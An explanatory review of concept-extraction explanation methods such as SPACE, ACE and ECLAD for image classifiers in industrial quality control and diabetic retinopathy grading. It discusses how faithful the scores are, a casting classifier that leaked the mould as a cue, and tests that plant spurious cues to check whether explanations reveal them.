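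$$\psi_o = \frac{\sum_{p \in o} S(p)}{\text{number of pixels in } o \text{ with } S(p) > 0}$$

The formula divides only by the number of pixels with a positive value, so the plain concrete around a thin crack doesn't lower the square's score. A square with 20 pixels at 0.9 and the rest at zero scores 0.9, while one with 1,000 pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero scores 0.5. Posada-Moreno and colleagues consider the rule robust to noisy heat maps. However, a square whose only positive pixel is a stray one at 0.95 would score higher than both, although this should be rare because Grad-CAM maps are smooth.

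With a six-by-six grid, SPACE keeps only three or four of the 36 squares in each image. This removes background before the grouping starts, but it also prevents SPACE from finding concepts in regions that Grad-CAM ranks low, however much the network relies on them.

Before grouping, SPACE compresses each square's activations to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The researchers applied the same compression to ACE in their experiments to make the comparison fairer.

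### Why enlarging a patch changes what the network detects

A convolutional filter covers a fixed number of pixels. If a crack is 3 pixels wide in a photograph of 210 by 210 pixels, and ACE cuts out a patch 35 pixels across and stretches it to full size, the crack becomes 18 pixels wide. A 3 by 3 pixel filter that responds to a thin dark line between two light areas then fits entirely inside the dark band and does not respond there. Deeper layers cover more of the image, but the pattern they receive is closer to a shadow or a joint than to a hairline crack.

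Many networks learn to tolerate changes in an object's size because their training photographs show objects at many distances. Quality-control cameras usually stay in one place, so a defect's size in the image reflects its actual size. Training on such images does not teach a network to classify an enlarged pinhole as a pinhole.

Padding causes a separate problem. A superpixel tends to end where the colour changes, which for a crack is its edge. ACE therefore removes the light concrete that made the dark area recognisable as a crack and replaces it with uniform grey. The comparison images are whole photographs without grey borders, so the linear classifier in TCAV can separate the two groups by the border alone, and the concept vector may then describe padded images instead of cracks. SPACE reduces this risk by treating its comparison squares in the same way as its concept squares.

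The drawback of repeating a square is that each copy ends abruptly at a seam, and a six-by-six grid gives the network 36 copies of the same piece of crack. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that quality-control networks rarely depend on such breaks, and advise against using SPACE on data with similar features. Cracks in concrete are abrupt breaks in a surface, so the warning may apply here. The comparison squares have seams too, which should cancel part of the effect.

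A newer method avoids padding, stretching and repetition. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, crops rectangles around the areas that activate the network and passes them through a version of the network that accepts images of any size. In tests on everyday photographs, people found the method's concepts more understandable and coherent than those of other methods. Its fidelity was only comparable to theirs in a test that removed concepts from the images, so cleaner example images do not guarantee a more faithful explanation.

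### Two explanations of one classifier

The concrete dataset contains 20,000 photographs of cracked surfaces and 20,000 of uncracked ones. Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on it, reaching a test accuracy of 99.9%. They then ran SPACE twice, with grids of three by three and six by six, and ACE three times, with 15, 50 and 200 patches per image.

Each SPACE run returned one concept. Its example images showed cracks, and it scored 1.0, the highest possible. About 80% of the concepts from ACE showed ordinary concrete and 20% showed cracks. Over 48% of the ACE concepts scored 0.0, and none scored above 0.61. In the run with 200 patches, the highest-scoring concepts contained no cracks.

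A meaningless concept averages 0.5 in TCAV, so a score of 0.0 means that the concept consistently counts against the class. Many of ACE's zeros may be correct, since unbroken concrete is evidence against "cracked". But most of ACE's crack concepts also scored close to 0.0, even though cracks should count towards the class.

An engineer with the SPACE explanation would conclude that cracks push the network towards "cracked", while one with the ACE explanation would conclude that they usually push it away. Both scores could be correct, because each describes a direction defined by different example images. ACE uses stretched, padded fragments, and SPACE uses repeated squares. But an engineer comparing the two explanations would see contradictory scores for two groups of pictures that could both be called "crack".

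The researchers also compared the methods on a larger scale, training three network designs with ten random seeds each. All 30 networks reached about 99.9% accuracy. The researchers called a concept "aligned" if they judged by eye that its examples matched the meaning of the class. The ranges below cover five settings of each method, with results for each setting averaged over ten seeds.

| Network | SPACE: concepts per run | SPACE: aligned | ACE: concepts per run | ACE: aligned |
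|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 3.0–12.4 | 94–100% | 14.0–19.5 | 14–45% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.9–13.0 | 86–89% | 12.6–18.8 | 14–63% |
| VGG-16 | 5.4–16.9 | 87–95% | 13.1–17.9 | 23–83% |

SPACE was ahead on every network, but by less than the example runs suggest. On VGG-16 with a six-by-six grid, SPACE returned 11 concepts on average, so the example run with a single concept was unusual. ACE did best on VGG-16 when it combined several patch sizes, as it was designed to. That way, 83% of its concepts were aligned, close to SPACE's lowest result of 87%.

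The larger comparison also covers only how the concepts looked. The paper reports importance scores for concrete only from the five example runs, all on VGG-16, so the evidence that ACE scores cracks wrongly is more limited than the evidence that it finds them less often.

### What the conclusion in favour of SPACE assumes

The case for SPACE depends on the assumption that the classifier uses cracks, which is the weakest part of the argument. If the classifier does use cracks, a good explanation should show them and score them highly, and SPACE did this while ACE did not.

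The assumption is reasonable because cracks are the only prominent difference between the two classes, and 30 networks learned to separate them almost perfectly. But a network could be just as accurate on test images from the same collection by using any other cue that accompanies the label throughout the collection, such as lighting or surface finish. The metal casting classifier in the same paper reached 100% test accuracy while relying partly on letters on the back of the parts.

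Judging alignment by eye doesn't help determine whether the classifier uses the cracks. Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out that anyone can recognise a crack, so the labels are probably accurate. But like an expert's outline of a tumour, they contain no information about the network. A program that found the cracks in the photographs without using the network would achieve 100% alignment.

The leather results show that a low alignment score is hard to interpret. In these images, the class of interest had a red mark on the surface, and the networks were at least 98% accurate. On ResNet-18 with a seven-by-seven grid, only 13% of SPACE's concepts were aligned on average, and ACE's best setting on that network reached 11%. The researchers treat this as a difficulty for the methods, but some networks may have used something other than the mark, and the alignment figures don't show which explanation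 is right.

The meaning of a score of 1.0 in this experiment is also doubtful. The researchers computed TCAV scores at the dense layer just before the conversion to probabilities. If only a weighted sum separates that layer from the logit, each repetition of TCAV gives either 0 or 1. An average score of 0.61 would then mean that the vector pointed towards "cracked" in 61% of repetitions, not in 61% of photographs.

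Activations this close to the output mostly reflect the network's decision. SPACE's comparison squares all came from sound concrete, because the dataset has only two classes. A group of squares that the network classifies as "cracked" is therefore likely to produce a positive direction, whatever led to that classification. The score of 1.0 is good evidence that the network distinguishes these squares from sound concrete, but weaker evidence that it does so because of the crack itself rather than a stain running alongside it.

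### Testing the scores on letters

The best reply to the charge of circularity is to use images whose important features are known by design. To validate ECLAD, Posada-Moreno and colleagues generated six datasets of coloured and textured letters, with a mask recording the exact pixels of each element. In one dataset, every image contains a plus sign and either an A or a B, and the label depends only on the letter. They balanced the other features between the classes, so that using them would not help a network classify the images.

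The test assigns each extracted concept to the element whose mask is closest, using the distance measure that ECLAD's developers designed for displaced masks. A concept counts as aligned if that element determines the label and the distance is below a threshold, so no person has to judge the pictures.

Representation correctness measures how close the aligned concepts are in location to their elements. It is the negative of the average distance between them, so a perfect method scores 0 and worse methods score lower.

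Importance correctness measures whether the scores are high for the right concepts:

$$\text{IC} = \frac{\overline{|I|}_{\text{aligned}} - \overline{|I|}_{\text{unaligned}}}{\max |I|}$$

Here $I$ is a concept's importance score, and the bars denote averages. Suppose a method scores the letter A at 1.0, the letter B at 0.6, and the plus sign and the background at 0.1 each. The letters average 0.8, the other two concepts average 0.1, and the largest score is 1.0, so importance correctness is 0.7. A method that scored everything equally would get 0.

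The location results for the letters were much the same as for the leather. ECLAD and ACE performed about equally well, and ConceptShap did worse. ECLAD did better than both on importance. The paper's summary reports this advantage in every experiment, but its detailed discussion reports it for only "most" combinations of dataset and network.

For one network trained on A and B, ECLAD found the A, the B and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign a score near zero. ACE found the B and the plus sign but not the A, and it scored some patches of plain background as important. The background was the same in both classes, so this is strong evidence that ACE's importance scores can be wrong.

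However, the measure ignores the sign of ACE's rescaled scores. To put ACE's scores on the same scale, the researchers double each TCAV score and subtract 1, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.0 into −1. If ACE gave the letter B a score of 0.0 for pictures of B, the test would therefore count it as fully important and correct. The same kind of error made ACE's explanation of the concrete classifier so misleading.

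A network can also solve the task using only one of the letters. If it detects only the B and labels everything else A, a faithful method should give the A a low score. That low score would count against the method in the test because the A is aligned. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features can keep a correct method from reaching 1.

This comparison did not include SPACE, so the letters don't directly support its score of 1.0 on cracks. The letters also don't resemble concrete much, because they have known outlines and backgrounds that the researchers controlled, while photographs of concrete contain pores, stains and variations in light that nobody has recorded or balanced. A closer test would add artificial cracks to a random half of a set of photographs of sound concrete. The crack would be the only systematic difference between the classes, and the rest of each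 image would stay realistic. The result would still apply to networks trained on those images, not to a classifier already in use.

### Counting signs instead of sizes

The ECLAD paper attributes part of ACE's trouble to the fact that TCAV ignores the size of each effect. This can reverse the order of importance. Take 100 photographs of cracked concrete and two concepts:

| Concept | Effect on the logit | TCAV score | Average effect |
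|---|---|---|---|
| Faint surface grain | +0.001 on all 100 photographs | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Wide crack | +2 on 60 photographs, −0.001 on 40 | 0.6 | about 1.2 |

The effects are the directional derivatives for each photograph. The crack's average effect is about 1,200 times that of the grain, yet an engineer reading the scores would rank the grain first. The statistical test that usually accompanies TCAV doesn't correct this, because a tiny effect passes easily if it is always positive.

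SPACE uses the same score, so its 1.0 for cracks does not show that cracks have a large effect. ECLAD takes the size of the effect into account, but it also relies on gradients, which describe how the network responds to a very small change. Removing a whole crack is a large change, and the network may respond to it differently. Measuring that response requires removing the crack from the image and running the network again.

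### Deletion and insertion tests

Akter and colleagues used deletion and insertion tests on their brain scans. The usual summary of a deletion test is the area under the curve that the predicted class's probability follows as the highest-ranked pixels disappear:

$$\text{deletion score} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{-f})\, df$$

Here $x_{-f}$ is the image without the top fraction $f$ of its pixels, and $c$ is the class the network originally predicted. A lower score is better.

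Suppose a crack covers 5% of a photograph, and the probability of "cracked" falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the crack disappears. If the explanation ranks the crack first, the score is 0.025. If it ranks the crack last, the probability stays at 1 until only the crack remains, and the score is 0.975.

A good explanation should have a high area under the curve in the insertion test. Both tests measure the explanation against the network's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

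The equivalent test for a concept explanation is to cover the pixels in a concept's mask, as in the test with the casting's shiny patch. This could show that a network's output doesn't depend on the crack, which a judgement by eye could not.

The main weakness is that something has to replace the deleted pixels. If an engineer fills a crack with black, a dark line of the same shape remains, and the network will probably still predict "cracked". The crack would then wrongly appear unimportant. Blurring could remove a thin crack more convincingly, but might leave a wide one visible. Either way, the network may also react to the alteration itself.

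Redundant evidence can also make the deletion test understate what the network uses. If a slab has two cracks and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one does not change the prediction, even though the network uses both. The test also measures little on sound concrete, because the evidence there is the absence of a crack, which leaves no particular place to delete.

### The 2026 audit of industrial heat maps

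*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested how much these choices matter. Its main dataset is made up of wafer maps, small pictures of silicon wafers that show which chips are faulty. The classifier has to recognise the pattern of faulty chips, such as a ring or a scratch, or report that there is none. The study tests heat maps rather than concept explanations, but it includes Grad-CAM, which SPACE uses to choose its squares, and DenseNet-121, one of the networks in the concrete study.

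The researchers trained four networks and chose a heat map method to suit each one's design. They used Grad-CAM for the three networks that process images as progressively smaller grids. The fourth, ViT-Tiny, divides the image into patches and exchanges information among all of them through learned weights called attention. For this network they used Attention Rollout, which combines those weights across layers to estimate each patch's contribution.

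They also applied RISE to all four. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of an image and gives high values to the parts that were visible when the network was confident. It needs no access to the network's internals, but it took 4,000 runs of the network per image in this study.

The table shows deletion scores for 198 wafer maps and one training run per network. Lower is better.

| Network and heat map | Deleted pixels set to zero | Deleted pixels blurred | RISE, pixels set to zero |
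|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

Deleting pixels in random order, by setting them to zero, gave 0.50 for the ResNet and 0.51 for the DenseNet, so Grad-CAM did about as well as chance on both. For the ResNet, it highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. The fault lay mostly in Grad-CAM's heat maps, because the networks did respond to particular pixels: RISE found ones whose removal quickly destroyed the prediction.

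ViT-Tiny had the most faithful heat map in this test and the lowest classification accuracy of the four networks. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to it instead, the deletion score rose to 0.49, about the level of random deletion. This supports their view that an explanation method has to suit how a network processes information.

Blurring the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero changed the ranking. ViT-Tiny went from best to nearly worst, and the ResNet became best. Jia and colleagues consider zero the better choice for wafer maps because it represents empty background, whereas blurring can preserve a cluster of faulty chips. On concrete, blurring could be the better choice, since black pixels resemble a crack. The researchers conclude that faithfulness, as these tests measure it, depends on the combination of network, explanation method and way of deleting pixels. A deletion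 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the deleted pixels.

The study repeated the audit on photographs of industrial objects with outlined defects, from the same MVTec collection as the leather. ViT-Tiny's heat maps overlapped most with the defects, with an IoU of 0.24 against 0.10 to 0.14 for the other networks, but they had the worst deletion score, at 0.77. The heat maps that would look best to an inspector were therefore the least faithful by this measure. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three grid-based networks, so it isn't a universal reference either. This part of the study used networks pretrained on everyday photographs and only one training run for each, so it is hard to say why the ranking changed.

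The audit does not show that SPACE failed on concrete. SPACE's chosen squares mostly contained cracks, so Grad-CAM can't have been stuck in one corner as it was on the wafers. But the wafer results make it risky to let Grad-CAM discard 90% of each image without checking its selection. An engineer could rerun SPACE with squares chosen at random, and again with squares ranked by RISE. If either run gives a high score to a patch of unbroken concrete, the original explanation was incomplete, and SPACE found a single crack concept partly because of Grad-CAM's filtering.

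## Finding cues the classifier should not use: the metal casting example

On concrete, SPACE found that the classifier used cracks, as expected. On metal castings, it also found two unexpected cues unrelated to defects. An explanation for high-stakes use has to reveal such cues, because engineers cannot list every wrong cue in advance. It also has to describe them more specifically than "something other than the defect", so that someone can remove them.

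### Deevio's castings

The photographs came from Deevio, a German company that worked with Posada-Moreno and colleagues on automated quality control. The set had 139 images of sound parts and 141 of defective ones, some showing the front and some the back. Most of the labelled defects were pinholes. The trained classifier labelled 100% of the test images correctly.

The researchers ran SPACE twice on the "defective" class, cutting each photograph into a nine-by-nine grid and then an 18-by-18 grid. The runs returned seven and eight concepts. One concept in each run failed the significance test, and the others scored between 0.71 and 1.0. Pinholes were among the top two concepts both times, which was good news. But some of the other high-scoring concepts showed a yellow line along an edge of the part, or letters on its back. (The paper leaves out the pictures of the letters for confidentiality,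 so readers have to take the researchers' word for those.)

An expert on the parts then explained that the defective ones had come from a different mould than the sound ones. The two moulds differed slightly in shape and had different identifying letters, and the network had learned these differences.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues call this target leakage, which usually means that the training data contain information about the label that will not be available when the classifier is used. This case does not quite fit that definition, because the letters will still be visible on new parts, but their connection to the defects will disappear as soon as either mould produces both sound and defective parts.

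Deevio's photographs are private. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (Müller, März and colleagues, 2022) is one of the papers in this field that use a public collection of 7,348 casting images. We can't infer anything about Deevio's classifier from results on those images.

### Why the test set could not expose the leak

Call the moulds A and B. The dataset then looks like this:

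| | Mould A | Mould B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound parts | 139 images | none |
| Defective parts | none | 141 images |

These images show no defective parts from mould A and no sound parts from mould B, so neither combination can appear in the training or test set, however the engineer divides the data. A network that recognised the mould and ignored the pinholes would therefore classify every test image correctly. Only images of the missing combinations could reveal the problem.

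Suppose the factory now casts 1,000 parts in mould A, and 20 of them have pinholes. A network that only recognised the mould would accept all 1,000, so it would be 98% accurate but miss every defect. Deevio's classifier also responded to pinholes, so it would probably have done better, but the test accuracy doesn't show how much better.

More images of the same kind would not have helped, because they would still have shown only sound parts from mould A and defective parts from mould B. If Deevio had held out a fifth of its images, a perfect score on those 56 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. A larger test set would reduce that upper limit, but only for these two groups of parts.

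Testing on images from the same collection as the training images is still normal practice. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, report 99.26% accuracy on steel defects using a single public collection for both. When they artificially degraded the test images, accuracy fell to 87.78% at the mildest level and below 40% at stronger ones. This is a useful test of fragility but a poor test for leakage, because degrading all the images in the same way leaves any connection between a cue and a label in place. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya also warn that heat maps do not prove a model correct and that the system still needs validation in a real factory.

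Training without defect labels may not avoid the problem. Anomaly detectors need no such labels because they learn what normal parts look like and flag parts that differ. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that these detectors can also produce correct outputs for the wrong reasons, and that detectors that do so can systematically miss a wide range of manufacturing defects.

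### What ACE missed and what the expert added

Posada-Moreno and colleagues also ran ACE on the casting classifier, with the same three patch settings as on concrete. One run gave high scores to large pieces of the part that included the yellow line. The other runs mostly returned background and plain metal with low scores. No ACE concept specifically showed pinholes, probably because the small patches had to be stretched too much and the large ones contained too much besides pinholes.

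According to the researchers, these results wrongly suggested that the network used only the yellow lines. An engineer with only ACE would have found part of the leak but concluded that the classifier couldn't detect pinholes at all, and might have abandoned a network that needed better training data. The paper withholds one concept from each ACE run for confidentiality, so readers can't check this comparison fully.

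Anyone could see from SPACE's pictures and scores that letters are not a defect. The yellow line is harder to judge, since a deformed edge can be a real casting defect. Only someone who knew how the parts were made, which the photographs do not show, could tell that both cues came from the mould.

The expert's explanation also changes how to fix the problem. An engineer who knew only about the letters might cover them up in every image and retrain. The network could then rely more on the slightly different shape of the parts, and would again score 100% on the test set. Once the engineer knows about the moulds, the obvious fix is to photograph defective parts from mould A and sound parts from mould B.

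### What the paper documents about the correction

Posada-Moreno and colleagues write that after the discovery "mitigation was possible with further actions". They do not describe the actions or report a retrained classifier's accuracy or its performance on new parts. Deevio's case is therefore good evidence that concept extraction can find a leak in a real dataset, but not that anyone repaired the classifier.

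The paper doesn't report a direct test of the letters either, such as covering them on photographs of defective parts and counting how many predictions change.

Müller and colleagues describe a system designed to let inspectors correct it. One program marks the defects on a casting and records their size, distance from the centre and elongation. Another learns rules from these records, such as "a large defect at the outer rim means the part is defective". An inspector can accept the verdict but reject the rule behind it. If the rule wrongly supports a "defective" verdict, the system adds an invented training example that fits the rule but is labelled not defective, so that the rule counts as a mistake when the program learns again. Learning takes less than ten seconds. The initial rules were 98% accurate, but the researchers had assigned the labels "more-or-less arbitrarily", so this shows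 only that the program can fit rules to labels.

The system works this way because its verdicts come from explicit rules. A convolutional network has no rule to reject, so the engineer has to change its training instead. One option is explanation-guided learning, which trains the network to produce explanations that highlight the right object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests whether this training changes the network's behaviour or only makes its explanations more plausible. It uses pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds, where the shortcut is a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. Deevio would have needed the same kind of check after any retraining.

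### Testing a list or extracting concepts

If Deevio's engineers had used TCAV with a list of suspected cues, they would have listed pinholes, the background and perhaps serial numbers. It is hard to imagine anyone listing a yellow line along one edge. The main argument for concept extraction is that it can find cues nobody thought to list, and the Deevio case supports it well.

A list of named concepts has advantages once an engineer suspects a particular cue. The engineer knows exactly which question the test should answer and can repeat the test on every new version of the classifier, whereas an extraction method may return different groups each time. It makes sense to extract concepts to find suspicious cues and then test those cues by name.

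The Deevio data illustrate how the named test can go wrong. *Probing the Probes* (2025) demonstrates that a concept activation vector can very accurately separate images with a concept from images without it while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. If Deevio's engineers had collected pictures of pinholes from their own defective parts, every picture would have shown metal from mould B. The vector labelled "pinhole" might then have encoded the mould, and a high score would have reassured them that the classifier was using pinholes when it was using the mould. Cropping tightly around the pinholes would reduce this risk, and adding pinholes from another source would reduce it further.

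### Planting a cue to see whether an explanation reveals it

Deevio's case ended well, but companies that looked at an explanation and noticed nothing have nothing to report. To find out how often explanations fail, researchers therefore have to plant a cue in the training data.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. Each planted cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) appeared only on images of one class, such as X-rays of children before puberty.

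They first checked that the network had learned the cue. They took images without it that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the cue's class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images that move to the cue's class}}{\text{images tested}}$$

If adding the tag changes the predicted class of 180 out of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.90. The researchers treated a network as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. An engineer at Deevio could have computed the same score by pasting the letters of mould B onto photographs of sound parts.

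TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it struggled to detect the blur even then. When a cue was not among the concepts tested, the other concepts' scores did not differ significantly between networks that relied on the cue and normal networks, so an engineer looking at those scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Saliency maps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity scale on which unrelated images score close to 0 and very similar ones score above 0.75. For tagged images, the maps of normal networks scored between 0.41 and 0.81, although these networks did not use the tag. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

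In the study, 200 people also rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a saliency method, and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

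| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the cue-reliant model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. This is fair but perhaps a little harsh. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the cue-reliant model one point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations made people hesitate, which isn't enough when a medical classifier relies on such a cue.

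The study did not test extraction methods such as SPACE and ECLAD, so its results do not apply directly to them. But an extraction method can find a cue only if the cue appears in the images it analyses. SPACE analysed Deevio's original photographs, which contained many letters from mould B. If the researchers had analysed only new defective parts from mould A, which lack those letters, SPACE could not have found the cue. The extraction should therefore include the training images. An engineer who has bought a finished classifier without them is much less able to find such cues.

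### Later tests and the limits of a clean explanation

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well explanation methods can detect unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare very different methods on this task and argues that some may be effective.

More recent experiments vary how strongly the network relies on the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a classifier at each step. The reliance on the block is the difference

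$$\Delta(s) = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{s}$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on images without blocks and $\text{acc}_{s}$ the accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate $s$. A classifier that scores 70% on clean images and 98% with blocks has a difference of −28 percentage points. If an explanation method is faithful, its scores for the real concepts should fall as this gap widens. This is a more demanding test than asking whether a method notices a cue that the network relies on almost completely. Most real leaks, including Deevio's, are probably partial.

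*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) scores a complete extraction procedure by whether its final description names the planted cue. The scoring also accounts for whether the classifier learned the cue, because a method could otherwise get credit for reporting a shortcut that the classifier never used.

Other researchers are trying to automate the search. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes an older technique that clusters the saliency maps of many images so that a group with an unusual pattern stands out. This is harder when the cue's position varies between images, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) criticises methods that assume the position is fixed.

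*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for unwanted cues without human inspection. It maps the connections between concepts inside a network and looks for concepts that the network relies on but that would rarely appear with the class in unbiased data. This might work for a freight car or a hummingbird, two of its examples, but it might well miss Deevio's letters, because defective castings would often have letters from mould B even in a balanced dataset.

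The hardest cues to find have no shape that a person could recognise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images although experts could not see any sign of it, and earlier work by the same group in which classifiers of Alzheimer's disease used such signals. In a factory, the equivalent might be a slightly different camera setting on the day someone photographed the defective parts. SPACE would cut such an image into squares, and all of them would have the altered colours, including those with pinholes. The explanation would show pinholes with a score of 1.0 and give viewers no reason to suspect the camera.

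An explanation that reveals no shortcuts therefore can't prove that the classifier uses none. It means only that this reviewer found nothing suspicious in what this method returned for these images. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) reaches a similar view and calls for independent tests of concept explanations under controlled changes to the image. For Deevio, the most informative independent test would have been to run the classifier on a few dozen parts that filled the two empty cells of the table, which requires no explanation method.

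### Textiles, carbon fibre and solar modules

*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* applies a faster version of ECLAD to three more industrial tasks, each using a DenseNet-121 network.

| Task | Images | Most important concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-fibre textiles with a reinforcing thread | 1,800 in six classes | Punctures, broken threads, missing bindings, bindings every 11 mm, bindings every 22 mm |
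| Carbon-fibre fabric pressed into a curved shape | Patches from 500 photographs, in three classes | Folds in two directions, gaps between threads |
| Solar modules | 5,000 in four classes | Missing panels, broken panels, foreign objects |

The networks for the two textile tasks reached perfect test accuracy. In all three cases the top concepts matched the cues that a human expert would use. This is encouraging, and the researchers treat it as evidence that the networks work as intended. But nobody planted a cue in these datasets, so a match can't show whether the method would have found a leak. The carbon-fibre photographs also came from only 25 pieces of fabric. The paper doesn't mention keeping all patches from one piece in the same set, so the same fold may have appeared in both the training and test images.

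The most useful new finding is that concept masks can direct an expert to possible labelling mistakes in the dataset, even when the classifier has no shortcut. In the carbon-fibre images, the "gap" concept appeared in some patches that people had labelled as normal, and these did contain gaps of various sizes. In the glass-fibre images, the "puncture" concept appeared where a thread had begun to break, which fits the experts' knowledge that punctures can cause breaks.

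The faster version can miss leaks that cover few pixels. It replaces ECLAD's importance score with one that needs only a single evaluation of the network per image. The new score adds up the sensitivities of all pixels in the concept's mask, whereas the original averaged them. A mark of 40 pixels with a sensitivity of 5 each would score 200, while a background of 10,000 pixels with a sensitivity of 0.1 each would score 1,000, even though each pixel of the mark is 50 times as influential. The researchers dismissed concepts with very low scores as unimportant, and a small identifying letter could easily be among them. An engineer looking for leaks should divide the score by the number of pixels in the mask or look at the low-scoring concepts too.

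### What inspectors look for

In *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) investigated what an inspector needs to know when judging a single part. They studied 11 inspectors of aircraft-engine components through 43 hours of observation, interviews and field experiments.

When these inspectors find a flaw, they identify its type, measure it, and compare it with the rules for that type and that area of the part. They then judge the flaw acceptable, acceptable after repair, or unacceptable, which requires much more than sorting parts into "defective" and "sound". Because tolerances depend on the type of flaw, two flaws of the same width and depth can lead to different decisions.

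Inspectors identify the type of defect by a few defining attributes. Nicks and dents are both impact marks and look alike, but a nick has raised material around its edge and a dent normally doesn't. An explanation that highlighted the whole mark would not help distinguish them. The inspector needs to know whether the classifier detected a raised edge, and why it chose "nick" over "dent".

Location matters because the rules are stricter in some zones of a component than in others, and because inspectors expect particular defects in particular places, depending on where the part sits in the engine. They use these expectations to work out what caused a flaw, which helps them identify it. At Deevio, similar knowledge of how a part gets its appearance exposed the moulds as a cue the classifier should not use.

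By this standard, neither SPACE nor ECLAD would give an inspector enough information about a casting. SPACE doesn't locate the defect on a particular part. ECLAD does, but it grouped all types of defect into one concept.

Cabour and colleagues propose an interface that names the defect and its zone, then shows which pixels count for and against each of two similar defect types. They illustrate the comparison with a scratched steel surface from a public dataset, but had not yet tested whether the interface helps inspectors. Inspectors often find the raised edge of a nick by running a stylus over it, and better software may not help if the edge doesn't show up in the photograph. The classifier must then be using some other cue to tell nicks from dents, and an explanation that reported a "raised edge" would be wrong.

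## Naming findings a clinician recognises: the diabetic retinopathy example

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy much as the aircraft inspectors judged flaws. They look for specific kinds of damage in a photograph of the retina, judge how much there is and where it lies, and look up the grade on a published scale. An explanation helps them only if its concepts match those findings at the level of detail the scale requires. "Damaged area" is too coarse, because a small bulge in a blood vessel and a newly grown vessel lead to different grades. Even "haemorrhage" may be too coarse if the grade depends on how many there are.

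### The five-level severity scale

A fundus image is a colour photograph of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. It shows the retina and its blood vessels. The studies in this section use six findings:

| Finding | What a doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | Tiny red dots where the wall of a small vessel bulges |
| Haemorrhages | Red spots or blotches of leaked blood |
| Hard exudates | Yellowish deposits with sharp edges |
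| Soft exudates | Pale, fluffy patches |
| Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) | Irregular, widened small vessels within the retina |
| Neovascularisation | Newly grown, fragile vessels |

The usual severity scale dates from 2003. Storås and Sundgaard (2023), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, summarise it as follows:

| Level | Findings |
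|---|---|
| 0 (none) | No abnormalities |
| 1 (mild) | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 (moderate) | More than microaneurysms, but less severe than level 3 |
| 3 (severe) | More than 20 haemorrhages within the retina in each quadrant, or definite beading of the veins in at least two quadrants, or prominent IRMA, with no sign of level 4 |
| 4 (proliferative) | Neovascularisation, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye |

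For level 1, it is enough to know which findings are present. Level 3 also depends on counts, quadrants and the word "prominent".

More than one set of grading rules is in use. NHS England has its own guidance, which it updated in December 2025, and *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) examines published schemes for gaps and overlaps. An explanation that refers to "level 2" should therefore state which scheme the level comes from.

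### What TCAV showed about a retinopathy classifier

In their original 2018 conference paper, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a classifier of the five levels of diabetic retinopathy. The findings they tested included microaneurysms, scars from laser treatment of the retina, and a concept labelled HMA. This abbreviation usually stands for haemorrhages and microaneurysms, but in the text they explain it only as "aneurysms". A clinician would want to know which meaning applies before reading any score.

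For level 4, the scores were high for findings that belong to that level and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did HMA, which is more common at level 2. The classifier also often graded level 1 images as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

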